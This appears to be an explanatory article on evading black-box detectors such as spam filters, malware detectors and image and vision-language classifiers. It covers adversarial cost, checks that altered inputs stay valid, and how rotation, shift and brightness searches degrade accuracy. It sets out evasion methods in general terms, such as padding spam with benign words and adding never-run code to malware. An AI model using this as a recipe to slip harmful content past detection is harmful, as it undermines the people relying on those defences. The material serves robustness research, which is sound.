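# Evading black-box classifiers with cheap transformations, and what this means for defence by detection

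## Black-box classifiers and how they are evaded

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, antivirus companies run them on files, and social media companies run them on the pictures that users upload. A classifier meant to pick out unwanted inputs is called a detector. A detector is a black box to most people who deal with it, because they can submit an input and see the answer but cannot see the code or the numbers that the program learned in training. Evasion means changing an unwanted input so that the detector lets it through while it still serves its purpose, such as altering spam that still advertises a product or malware that still runs.

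Many defences depend on a detector, and they can only be as good as that detector is on deliberately altered inputs. Detectors are often far less accurate on these inputs than on ordinary ones.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector usually computes a score and then compares it with a threshold. In Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an online course, a spam filter outputs a probability between 0 and 1 that a message is spam. Every message that scores above a chosen threshold goes to the spam folder. With the threshold at 0.5, messages scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both go there, but with the threshold at 0.95, only the second does. Some filters have two thresholds. SpamBayes, which *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) covers, uses them to sort mail into spam, "ham" (legitimate mail) and unsure.

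A false positive is an acceptable input that the detector flags, such as an invoice sent to the spam folder. A false negative is an unwanted input that it lets through. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so the operator must decide which error is worse. That decision also depends on how rare unwanted inputs are. Suppose one message in 10,000 is spam and the filter wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages, which is its false-positive rate. Out of a million messages, it flags about 10,000 legitimate ones and catches at most 100 pieces of spam. Few operators would accept that, so they raise the threshold, and an evader then doesn't have to lower a message's score as much to get it through.

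### A filter with two features

Take a spam filter that counts only two words:

score = 2 × (occurrences of "prize") − 1.5 × (occurrences of "meeting")

The filter flags any message that scores above 3. A message that contains "prize" twice and no "meeting" scores 4, so the filter flags it. If the sender adds one line that mentions a meeting, the score drops to 2.5 and the message goes through with the offer intact. On a graph of the two word counts, the points that score exactly 3 form a straight line. This line is the decision boundary, where the filter's decision changes, and adding "meeting" moves the message across it.

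The operator might respond by lowering the threshold to 1.5, which catches the altered message, since it scores 2.5. But the filter now also sends some legitimate mail to the spam folder, such as an honest note that mentions a prize once and scores 2. The spammer can get past the new threshold by adding a second "meeting", which lowers the message's score to 1.

Real filters of this type have the same structure with many more features. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two of them on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Each had just under 290,000 features and consisted of a list of weights and a threshold. The mail server Stalwart still uses this design. Its documentation describes its statistical classifier as a linear model over words, header properties and domains, although the classifier's result is only one part of a message's total score.

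Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights in two spam filters so that a total of −1 would get the median blocked spam message past the filter. The most negative single weight was −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, nearly two thirds of the total needed, and −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. The maximum entropy filter had the larger single weak points, but it was also more accurate on unaltered mail, with 31% fewer false negatives at the same false-positive rate. Large weights help only attackers who can find them, however. Naive Bayes was somewhat easier to defeat for attackers who had to guess.

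### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full knowledge knows the model's design, learned weights and training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this the white-box setting in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. In practice, attackers can get the weights, though not necessarily the training data, whenever a developer publishes a model. For example, anyone can download the models in RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers trained to resist attack. Anyone with a neural network's weights can calculate its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest.

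The next level down is access to scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes what information several commercial services returned. Clarifai's detector of adult images returned a probability for any picture. After the first 2,500 predictions it charged $2.40 or more per thousand, so a million queries cost about $2,400. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only some of the top classes, and those scores were not probabilities. These details may well have changed since 2018. Scores help an attacker because they show whether a change that failed to evade the classifier still brought the input closer to evading it. In the two-word filter, a message containing "prize" three times scores 6, and adding one "meeting" lowers the score to 4.5. The filter still flags the message, but a spammer who sees the score fall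 knows to continue, and has learned much more than one who sees only the label "spam" both times.

Many systems return only a label. In the same survey of services, Google Photos tagged users' pictures without giving scores. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) adds the examples of social media filters, which post or block a picture, and phone authentication, which unlocks the phone or keeps it locked. An attack that uses only these labels is called a decision-based attack.

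Finally, the attacker may be unable to query the classifier at all. A spammer without an account behind a company's mail filter, for example, never learns whether a message got through. The attacker can then either guess or try a transfer attack, which means building a substitute model, finding an input that evades it, and hoping the same input evades the real classifier. Guessing can backfire. Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been padding their mail with random words. Adding words that were common in news articles or everyday English but rare in spam worked much better.

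Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call black-box attacks "zero-knowledge" but point out that the attacker always knows something. An attacker knows what the detector is for, and so has a fair idea of its training data. The attacker also needs some notion of which features the detector uses. For example, adding code that never runs to malware does not help it evade a detector that examines only the program's behaviour while it runs.

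### Adversarial examples and distance

An adversarial example is a validly changed input that the classifier gets wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual illustration of two panda pictures that look identical to a person, although the network classifies only one correctly.

Which changes count as valid depends on the kind of input. For images, researchers mostly replace validity with a limit on distance, because a computer can check a distance. In the definition that Debenedetti and colleagues use, a new picture x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Here f is the classifier, x is the original picture, y is its true class, ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two pictures, and ε is the largest distance allowed.

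Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three distances in wide use. The simplest counts the pixels that differ. The other two measure the size of the differences, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1:

- The largest change, written ℓ∞, is the biggest difference at any single value. It puts no limit on how many values change.
- The Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. It can stay small when many values change slightly.

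An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step on a 0-to-1 scale is 1/255. If an attack may change each value by at most 8/255, it can move each one up to eight steps in either direction. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, a change of at most about 3% of the full range. RobustBench uses this limit in its test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A 2019 model shown as an example on the RobustBench page, though no longer the best, classifies 59.53% of the pictures correctly under attacks that may use the full limit.

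Two changes to a picture can be almost equal in Euclidean distance but very different in the largest change they make to any single value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Moving every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, and turning a single black pixel white gives about 1.73. The largest change to any value is about 0.03 in the first case and 1, the maximum, in the second. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they leave the search for a better one to others.

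*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter, using the same arithmetic as in the two-word filter. If a linear score has n input values whose weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε, in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by ε × m × n. No value changes by more than ε, however big the picture is, but the shift in the score grows with n. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a limit of 8/255 allows a shift of more than 4,700 times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, although not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a large image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no one can see.

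Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel out. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) shows the difference on handwritten digits. Noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large caused all of them to be misclassified.

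Biggio and Roli think the field's interest in tiny changes has misled people about security. Minimal changes are the right way to measure how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will change the input as much as the limits allow to get well past it. Biggio and Roli would rather see a curve showing how a detector's performance falls as the permitted change grows.

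### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were evading filters before researchers had a theory of evasion. They misspelled the words that filters had learned to block and added words typical of honest mail. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers moved their text into attached images around 2005, then covered it with noise when filters began to extract text from images.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a formal game. Each change to a message has a cost, and getting a message through has a value. The spammer makes the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, provided the cost is less than the value. For example, a spammer has no reason to edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Their analysis assumed that each side knows everything about the other,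 which they admitted was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who has to learn about the filter by sending test messages.

These early targets were linear, and for some years researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist evasion. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their strongest evasion strategy had succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli attribute this low rate to the choice of attack, which was suited to linear models. Also in 2013, Biggio's group published a gradient-based attack that evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks.

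Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness that year, though they were trying to understand what image networks learn, not to evade them. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer, and for every network and picture they tried, they found one that was hard to see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, a name still in use. Much of the later literature dates the field from this paper, but Biggio and Roli spend a good part of *Wild Patterns* correcting that history.

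Evasion outside the laboratory tends to be cruder. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts by fraudsters to fool its face checks and claim unemployment benefits. They used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, none of which requires the classifier's gradient.

### What an evader spends

An attacker trying to evade a detector has reason to limit how much they change the input, how many queries they make and how many alarms they raise. Each change may damage what the attacker wants to deliver. Queries take time and sometimes money. The detector raises an alarm when it flags a query as unwanted, and enough alarms may lead the operator to suspend the attacker's account.

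An attacker can often make fewer changes to an input by sending the classifier more queries. Lowd and Meek needed up to 150 added words to get half of the blocked spam past either filter without feedback, but 30 when they could send test messages. Their search started from a message that was only just classified as spam and tested candidate words on it one at a time, so every word that failed to help produced another flagged message.

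## Changing an input without breaking it

An evader has to keep whatever makes an input useful. A forbidden picture must still show viewers the same thing, a false news story must still make the same claim, and malware must still do its damage.

Further requirements depend on who will see the result. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) lists four possible requirements for altered text and shows how changes to a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", can break each one. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. Replacing letters with digits and symbols takes the spelling too far from the original, and "Am I gonna compare thee" may make a reader suspect tampering. Few attackers have to meet all four. A student disguising a plagiarised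 essay needs good grammar, but people who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't mind as long as the meaning survives.

An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its true class. Morris and colleagues give an exception, in which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer for a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English.

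### What a change costs the attacker

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, put a price on each change. They start from the input that the attacker would most like to send, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and charge for every departure from it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, write this adversarial cost function in a more general form:

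A(x) = ( Σ cᵢ × |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here xᴬ is the input the attacker wants, x is an altered version, and xᵢᴬ and xᵢ are their values for feature i. The weight cᵢ sets how heavily a change to that feature counts. When p = 1, the formula multiplies each change by its weight and adds up the results, which Nelson and colleagues consider a natural measure of how much someone has edited an email. When p = 2 and every weight is 1, it gives the Euclidean distance. A weight can be infinite, for a feature the attacker must not change, or zero, for one the attacker does not care about.

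The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier lets through (strictly, the greatest lower bound on those costs, since there may be no single lowest-cost input when features vary continuously). An attacker who can only query the classifier may be unable to find the exact minimum, so the theory also defines a near-optimal evasion as an input that gets through at a cost of at most (1 + ε) times the minimum. Here ε is a tolerance on cost, not the limit on distance it denotes in the definition of an adversarial example.

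To see how this works, add the number of links to the two-word spam filter:

score = 2 × (occurrences of "prize") + 1 × (links) − 1.5 × (occurrences of "meeting")

The filter still flags any message that scores above 3. The spammer's preferred message contains "prize" twice, one link and no "meeting", so it scores 5. Deleting a "prize" weakens the pitch, and the spammer prices that at 3. Adding a "meeting" costs 1. The link leads to the shop, so its price is infinite. With p = 1, some of the spammer's options are:

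| Change to the message | Score | Cost | Gets through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | No |
| Add one "meeting" | 3.5 | 1 | No |
| Add two "meetings" | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Add three "meetings" | 0.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Delete one "prize" | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Delete the link, add one "meeting" | 2.5 | Infinite | Yes |

The minimal adversarial cost is 2. If ε is 0.5, the spammer will accept any cost up to 3, and three of these messages qualify.

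Lowd and Meek give a shortcut for linear classifiers whose features vary continuously. The attacker should change only the feature with the largest absolute weight per unit of cost. That ratio is 1.5 for "meeting", about 0.67 for "prize" and zero for the link. The score has to fall by 2, which takes 1⅓ added mentions of "meeting" at a cost of 1.33. Words can only be added whole, so the real minimum is higher. With p = 2 the shortcut no longer holds, because squaring makes one large change cost more than several small ones. The lowest-cost evasion would then add about 0.84 of a "meeting" and remove 0.37 of a "prize". Such fractional changes are impossible for words but possible for the brightness of pixels.

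The formula is limited for real inputs because it penalises each feature change separately, regardless of what else changes. Deleting one of two mentions of "prizes" does little harm to an advertisement, but deleting both may remove the offer, and no fixed penalty per word can reflect that difference.

### Why distance is a poor stand-in

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image with a distance that weights every pixel equally. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such distances. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth of them assumed without evidence that the distances match human perception well.

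Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a slightly rotated picture usually looks much the same to a person but can be far from the original in pixel distance. Moving a picture sideways has the same effect. An extreme example is a 32 × 32 picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, but a viewer would still see the same stripes. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is the square root of 3,072, or about 55, which is the largest possible for a colour picture of that size and about 32 times the distance produced by changing every value by 8/255.

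Distance also fails to separate harmless changes from ones that replace the content. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean size of 19. They also added random noise of the same size to the original photograph. The noise is visible, but the picture still shows a goldfinch. Much smaller changes can alter the content of simple images. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

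*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a set of lecture slides (Goodfellow, 2018), shows that three common distance measures (the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes and the Euclidean distance) all put certain pairs of different digits closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. Measuring distance by the largest change to any single pixel avoids this mistake, because a 7 and a 9 will nearly always differ completely in at least one pixel. Goodfellow adds that other examples favour other measures.

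Limiting how much each pixel can change doesn't always preserve an image's content. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits by hand, moving no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 88% of cases people then read a different digit. They tested these images on a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of ordinary test digits under any change within that limit. It matched people's answers on only 12% of the hand-altered digits, because it kept giving the original answer, such as "3" for a 3 that had become a 5. A limit of 0.4 is far looser than the 8/255 (about 0.03) common for photographs, and in 2020 only simple digit images had classifiers that could withstand changes so large. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem with photographs once classifiers for them become robust enough.

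They also prove that nobody can expect to find a perfect distance, meaning one that places every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Building one is as hard as building a classifier that never errs, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by keeping one labelled picture per class and giving each new picture the label of the nearest. An imperfect distance could still be useful.

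### From features to real objects

In the theory of adversarial cost, an attacker can submit any combination of feature values. A real spammer has to submit an email, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that finding an object that has given features is generally difficult. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) study this difficulty in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of numerical descriptions the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its description x = φ(z).

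An attacker can easily turn altered features back into a picture, because pixel values can be set directly. Doing the same for a program is much harder. A detector of Android malware may record only whether an app requests certain permissions or contains certain web addresses. Many apps share the same set of recorded features, and some sets match no working app.

Pierazzi and colleagues want anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four constraints:

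- The available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. For example, an attacker may be able to add code to an app but not remove any.
- The preserved semantics are whatever must stay the same. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence as passing a chosen set of tests.
- Plausibility means that the altered object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
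- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives routine cleaning, such as compressing a picture or stripping unused code from a program.

They use these constraints to find weaknesses in earlier work. For example, an attack by Grosse and colleagues added entries to the file in which an Android app declares what it needs. This didn't change the app's behaviour, but a defender could look for permissions that the app never uses and ignore them.

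Changing a real object also tends to alter features that the attacker did not mean to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose the three-feature spam filter also adds 0.8 for each "free", and the spammer adds the word "meeting" by writing "Are you free for a meeting?" Each such line lowers the score by 0.7 instead of 1.5, so the spammer needs three lines instead of two to get below 3. In software, adding a call to a system function also adds the code that prepares its inputs and the libraries it depends on. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. Code copied from a harmless app to gain one harmless-looking feature may contain enough suspicious features to make the malware easier to detect.

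Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted combination of feature values gets past the detector, no valid change to the real object will either. They also prove that if such a combination exists, the attacker is certain to succeed provided that some valid transformation can produce each permitted change of features. This condition roughly holds for attacks on image classifiers but generally not for attacks on malware detectors, so an experiment that alters only lists of features may make a malware detector look easier to evade than it is. Of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the six years before their own, they count roughly 40 on malware, and many of those never produced an altered program.

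### Checking that a change is valid

For pictures and text, the most direct check is to ask people, but their answers depend heavily on the question. The program TextFooler swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier errs. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced it, asked judges whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, counting "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. The averages were 0.91 and 0.86 on two sets of sentences. Morris and colleagues instead asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree".

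Morris and colleagues think people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ. The question's wording may not explain the whole gap, since the two groups did not attack all the same classifiers and texts. But some of the altered sentences are plainly invalid. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, and many readers would say the new answer was correct.

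Judges can also say whether an input looks altered, which is separate from whether its content survived. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) measures the first as naturalness and the second as validity. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The altered pictures came from six attacks that recolour or redraw an image without a limit on pixel distance. For every attack, the altered pictures averaged below zero and the real ones above it, although earlier papers had presented such changes as imperceptible. This is strong evidence that the altered pictures do not look real, but it does not show whether their content survived, because people can still recognise a lizard in an odd colour.

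Human studies are slow, and one run of the SCOOTER study costs about £215. Similarity scores are quick enough to compute for every candidate, but they can be badly wrong. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), automatic scores for altered texts ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, but a manual check found that only about 11% had kept their meaning. One change turned "Teck was a professional athlete" into "Teck was a professional maid". The scoring program compared long texts sentence by sentence and averaged the results, so one false sentence hardly lowered the score.

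Scores for pictures have similar problems. Fazlija and colleagues found that automatic quality measures ranked the six attacks in almost the opposite order to people, and put first the attack whose pictures people rated as most obviously modified. *E-LPIPS* (2019) shows that LPIPS, a widely used similarity score based on a neural network, can rate pictures that look quite different to people as close, and barely visible changes as large. A learned score has its own adversarial examples, so a search that only has to satisfy the score may exploit its mistakes.

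Stricter checks can change a study's conclusion. When Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of three sets of reviews, and on one it fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore estimates a "real" success rate, which counts an evasion only if human judges find that the text kept its meaning.

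For programs, the simplest check is to compile the altered code. This catches broken syntax, but successful compilation is little evidence that the program still behaves the same way. If someone changes "less than" to "at most" in a loop condition, the program still compiles but may run the loop one extra time.

Running the program reveals more. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started their altered apps on a phone emulator, but they call this only a "smoke test" because it cannot explore every path through an app. Malware that steals passwords only when its victim opens a banking app could pass such a test even if the alteration had broken the theft. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, ran more checks when they rewrote programs to make security flaws harder for AI agents to find. They rebuilt each program, ran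 the project's own tests, and compared the new version's outputs with the original's on inputs collected during 48 hours of fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. They also confirmed that the original flaw was still there. They say these checks do not guarantee equivalence, since the two versions could differ on an untested input.

The alternative is to use only changes that cannot affect behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues placed their added code behind conditions that are never true, so it never runs. Behaviour then stays the same for every input, but only if the software that makes the changes has no bugs. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) tested 39 transformations that four publications had presented as preserving behaviour. They applied each one to real functions and checked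 up to 20 results by hand. They found that 23 changed what the code did, and they warn that the other 16 may contain faults they missed.

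## Rotations, shifts and other simple transformations

Some evasions take little effort and no knowledge of the classifier. The attacker picks an edit that preserves the content, such as rotating or shifting a picture, and submits a few versions until one evades the classifier. Such an edit has only a few settings, such as an angle and a distance, so there are few versions to try. Brightness changes work the same way, and so do the compression and resizing that cause errors in detectors of AI-generated images.

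Engstrom and colleagues, who pointed out how badly pixel distance measures rotations and shifts, also tested how often these changes fool a classifier.

### Searching over angles and shifts

Their transformation turns a picture by an angle θ about its centre, then moves it by δu pixels along one axis and δv along the other. If the centre is the point (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to (u′, v′), where:

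u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Rotating an image by 30° moves a pixel at (100, 0) to about (86.6, 50), and shifting the image 24 pixels along the first axis then moves that pixel to about (110.6, 50). The new positions are rarely whole numbers, so the software blends neighbouring pixels. It fills the empty corners with black.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size in each direction. That is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 24 pixels for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched for settings that fool the network in three ways:

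- Gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Calculating the direction requires the network's weights.
- Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles spaced 2° apart, which makes 775 settings.
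- Worst-of-k draws k settings at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst.

An attacker who sees only labels can still use grid search or worst-of-k, stopping at the first wrong answer. Neither method uses earlier answers to choose later queries, so the attacker can choose all the settings in advance.

Here is how accurate ordinary networks of the time were under each search:

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
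|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Grid search over rotations and shifts cut accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, ten random tries caused most of that drop. Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On ImageNet, searching over shifts alone reduced accuracy to 60%, while searching over rotations alone reduced it to 45%.

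The networks might have failed because part of a picture can leave the frame when it moves. To check, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each picture with a black border wide enough to keep all of it in view. Accuracy on ImageNet under grid search was even lower, at 15%.

### Why gradients do badly and blind trial does well

Even with full access to the weights and 200 steps, gradient search did only about as well as a single random setting on ImageNet, and slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

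Gradient search works poorly here because of the shape of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual pictures at different angles and shifts, and found many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the network's answer. Gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. Suppose a network is slightly less sure of a dog picture when it is rotated by 5° than at the angles on either side, but only gets it wrong at −18°. A search that starts at 3° will move to 5° and stay there. For the digits, the loss had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search little direction.

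Gradients work much better for changing individual pixels than for choosing rotations and shifts. Earlier research had found that the peaks in the loss over pixel changes tend to be of similar height, so it matters little which one the search climbs. A photograph also has hundreds of thousands of values to adjust, and some combination of them will nearly always raise the loss further. With only an angle and two shifts to adjust, a search can easily reach a point where every small change lowers the loss.

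Having so few settings also makes blind search practical. A grid of 775 points covers the permitted rotations and shifts fairly well. Searching over pixels in the same way is infeasible, since trying every combination of just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture would take 2³⁰⁷² queries.

When only one setting varies, spacing the tries evenly can save queries. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely an image model's internal description of a picture varied under different levels of JPEG compression. Five evenly spaced levels came close to the full spread, while random sampling needed about twenty.

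### How repeated tries add up

Suppose a random transformation gets a picture past a detector 10% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. With twenty tries, the chance of at least one success rises to about 88%. In general, for k independent tries that each succeed with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

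Real attacks gain less from repetition, because some pictures are much easier to disguise than others and the 10% is an average. In the extreme case, one picture in ten gets through at every setting and the rest never do, so ten tries succeed 10% of the time, the same as one try. In a milder case, half the pictures get through on 2% of tries and the other half on 18%. The average is still 10%, but ten tries succeed on about 18% of the first half and 86% of the second, or 52% overall.

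On ImageNet, one random setting lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 63.4%, so roughly 83% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly stayed correct. If tries were independent, ten of them would have lowered accuracy to about 12%, but the measured figure was 48%. A picture that has failed ten times is probably hard to get past the classifier, so the eleventh try is less likely to succeed than the first, and each failure adds another flagged query.

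Tries on the same picture can also be too similar to count as independent. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, questions about 560 pictures, then repeated the questions with each picture shifted sideways by eight different distances, up to 16 pixels in either direction. On average, each shift changed 8% of the answers. At least one of the eight shifts changed 19% of the answers, compared with the 49% expected if the shifts had acted independently.

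They also rotated the pictures by 30° in each direction. Each rotation again changed about 8% of the answers, but 15% changed under at least one of the two, as expected if the two effects were independent. A shift of 12 pixels produces nearly the same picture as a shift of 16, whereas opposite rotations produce quite different ones. This suggests that an attacker gains more from a few varied tries than from many similar ones. The rotation figures need some caution because the answers to many of the questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depend on which way up the picture is.

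### How newer models compare

Image networks have become steadier since Engstrom and colleagues tested them, particularly against shifts. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a fixed one-pixel change, with no search, fooled the networks of the day 30% of the time. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the frame of a photograph by one pixel, as if the camera had turned slightly. A random move changed the label 5.5% of the time for ResNet-50, an older design, and 2.4% of the time for DINOv2, a newer model from Meta. Only part of the drop from 30% is progress, since the 2018 test also placed a resized picture inside a larger one.

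Shifman and Weiss also let an attacker choose the worst shift of up to nine pixels. The older ResNet-50 kept its label on 70% of pictures, and two newer networks, DINOv2 and the large version of ConvNeXt, kept theirs on 84% and 86%. The attacker therefore succeeded about half as often against ConvNeXt as against ResNet-50.

Rotation still causes more errors. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, found that rotating the test pictures lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80% to 68% and ConvNeXt-B's from 84% to 75%. Each picture was rotated only once, and an attacker who could choose the angle would lower accuracy further.

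Much of the recent work tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made 15 copies of each picture in a set of science questions, each roughly half a photographic stop brighter or darker than the original. They counted how often at least one copy changed the model's answer:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Questions with a changed answer |
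|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The two commercial models, at the top of the table, are clearly steadier than the two small open ones. Some of their changed answers may be variation between runs, because the researchers could not make every model answer deterministically. On medical images, rotations of only 1.5° to 4° changed the answer at least once for 57% of questions with Qwen3-VL-8B and 63% with Gemma-3-12B. The search could use up to 50 tries per question.

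These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so small differences can grow as they write. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for two nearly identical pictures until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. It then reached different conclusions about the two pictures.

The models also tended to fail on the same questions. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B also failed on 31 of these. An attacker could therefore save some queries to a paid model by using a free one to guess which pictures are worth trying.

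Size alone does not seem to protect a model against these transformations. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, compared open models of several sizes and found that the larger ones were more accurate but no more stable. For the smallest Qwen model they tested, 6% of shifts changed the answer, and 17% of pictures had at least one shift that did so. These figures are close to those for GPT-4o, although the two studies used different questions.

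A changed answer is not always an evasion. In Wani and colleagues' test, shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones but also 618 wrong answers into correct ones. A detector is evaded only when an unwanted input that it would have flagged gets through, so these percentages probably overstate the danger to a detector. However, none of the newer studies repeats the 775-setting search, and a current network might still do badly under it.

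### Training and voting

The obvious remedy is augmentation, which means training the network on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. Engstrom and colleagues found that it nearly solved the problem for digits, raising accuracy under grid search from 26% to 96%. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 3% to 59%. On ImageNet it barely helped, and the network became much worse on unaltered pictures:

| Training on ImageNet | Unaltered pictures | Grid search | Grid search, with voting |
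|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 31% | 40% |
| Augmentation up to 30° | 66% | 33% | 44% |
| Augmentation up to 40° | 66% | 34% | 47% |
| Worst of ten | 76% | 53% | 56% |

Standard training already includes a mild form of augmentation, random cropping. Without it, accuracy under grid search was only 17%.

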